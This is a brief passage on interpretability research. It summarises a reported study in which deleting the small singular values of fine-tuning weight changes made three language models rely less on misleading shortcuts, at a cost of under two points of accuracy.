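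In a few cases, such edits have linked some of a matrix's singular values to a recognisable behaviour. *Shortcuts in the Tail* reports that deleting the small singular values of the weight change from fine-tuning made three language models rely less on misleading shortcuts, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers could not see this effect in the sizes of the singular values and found it only by testing the edited models.
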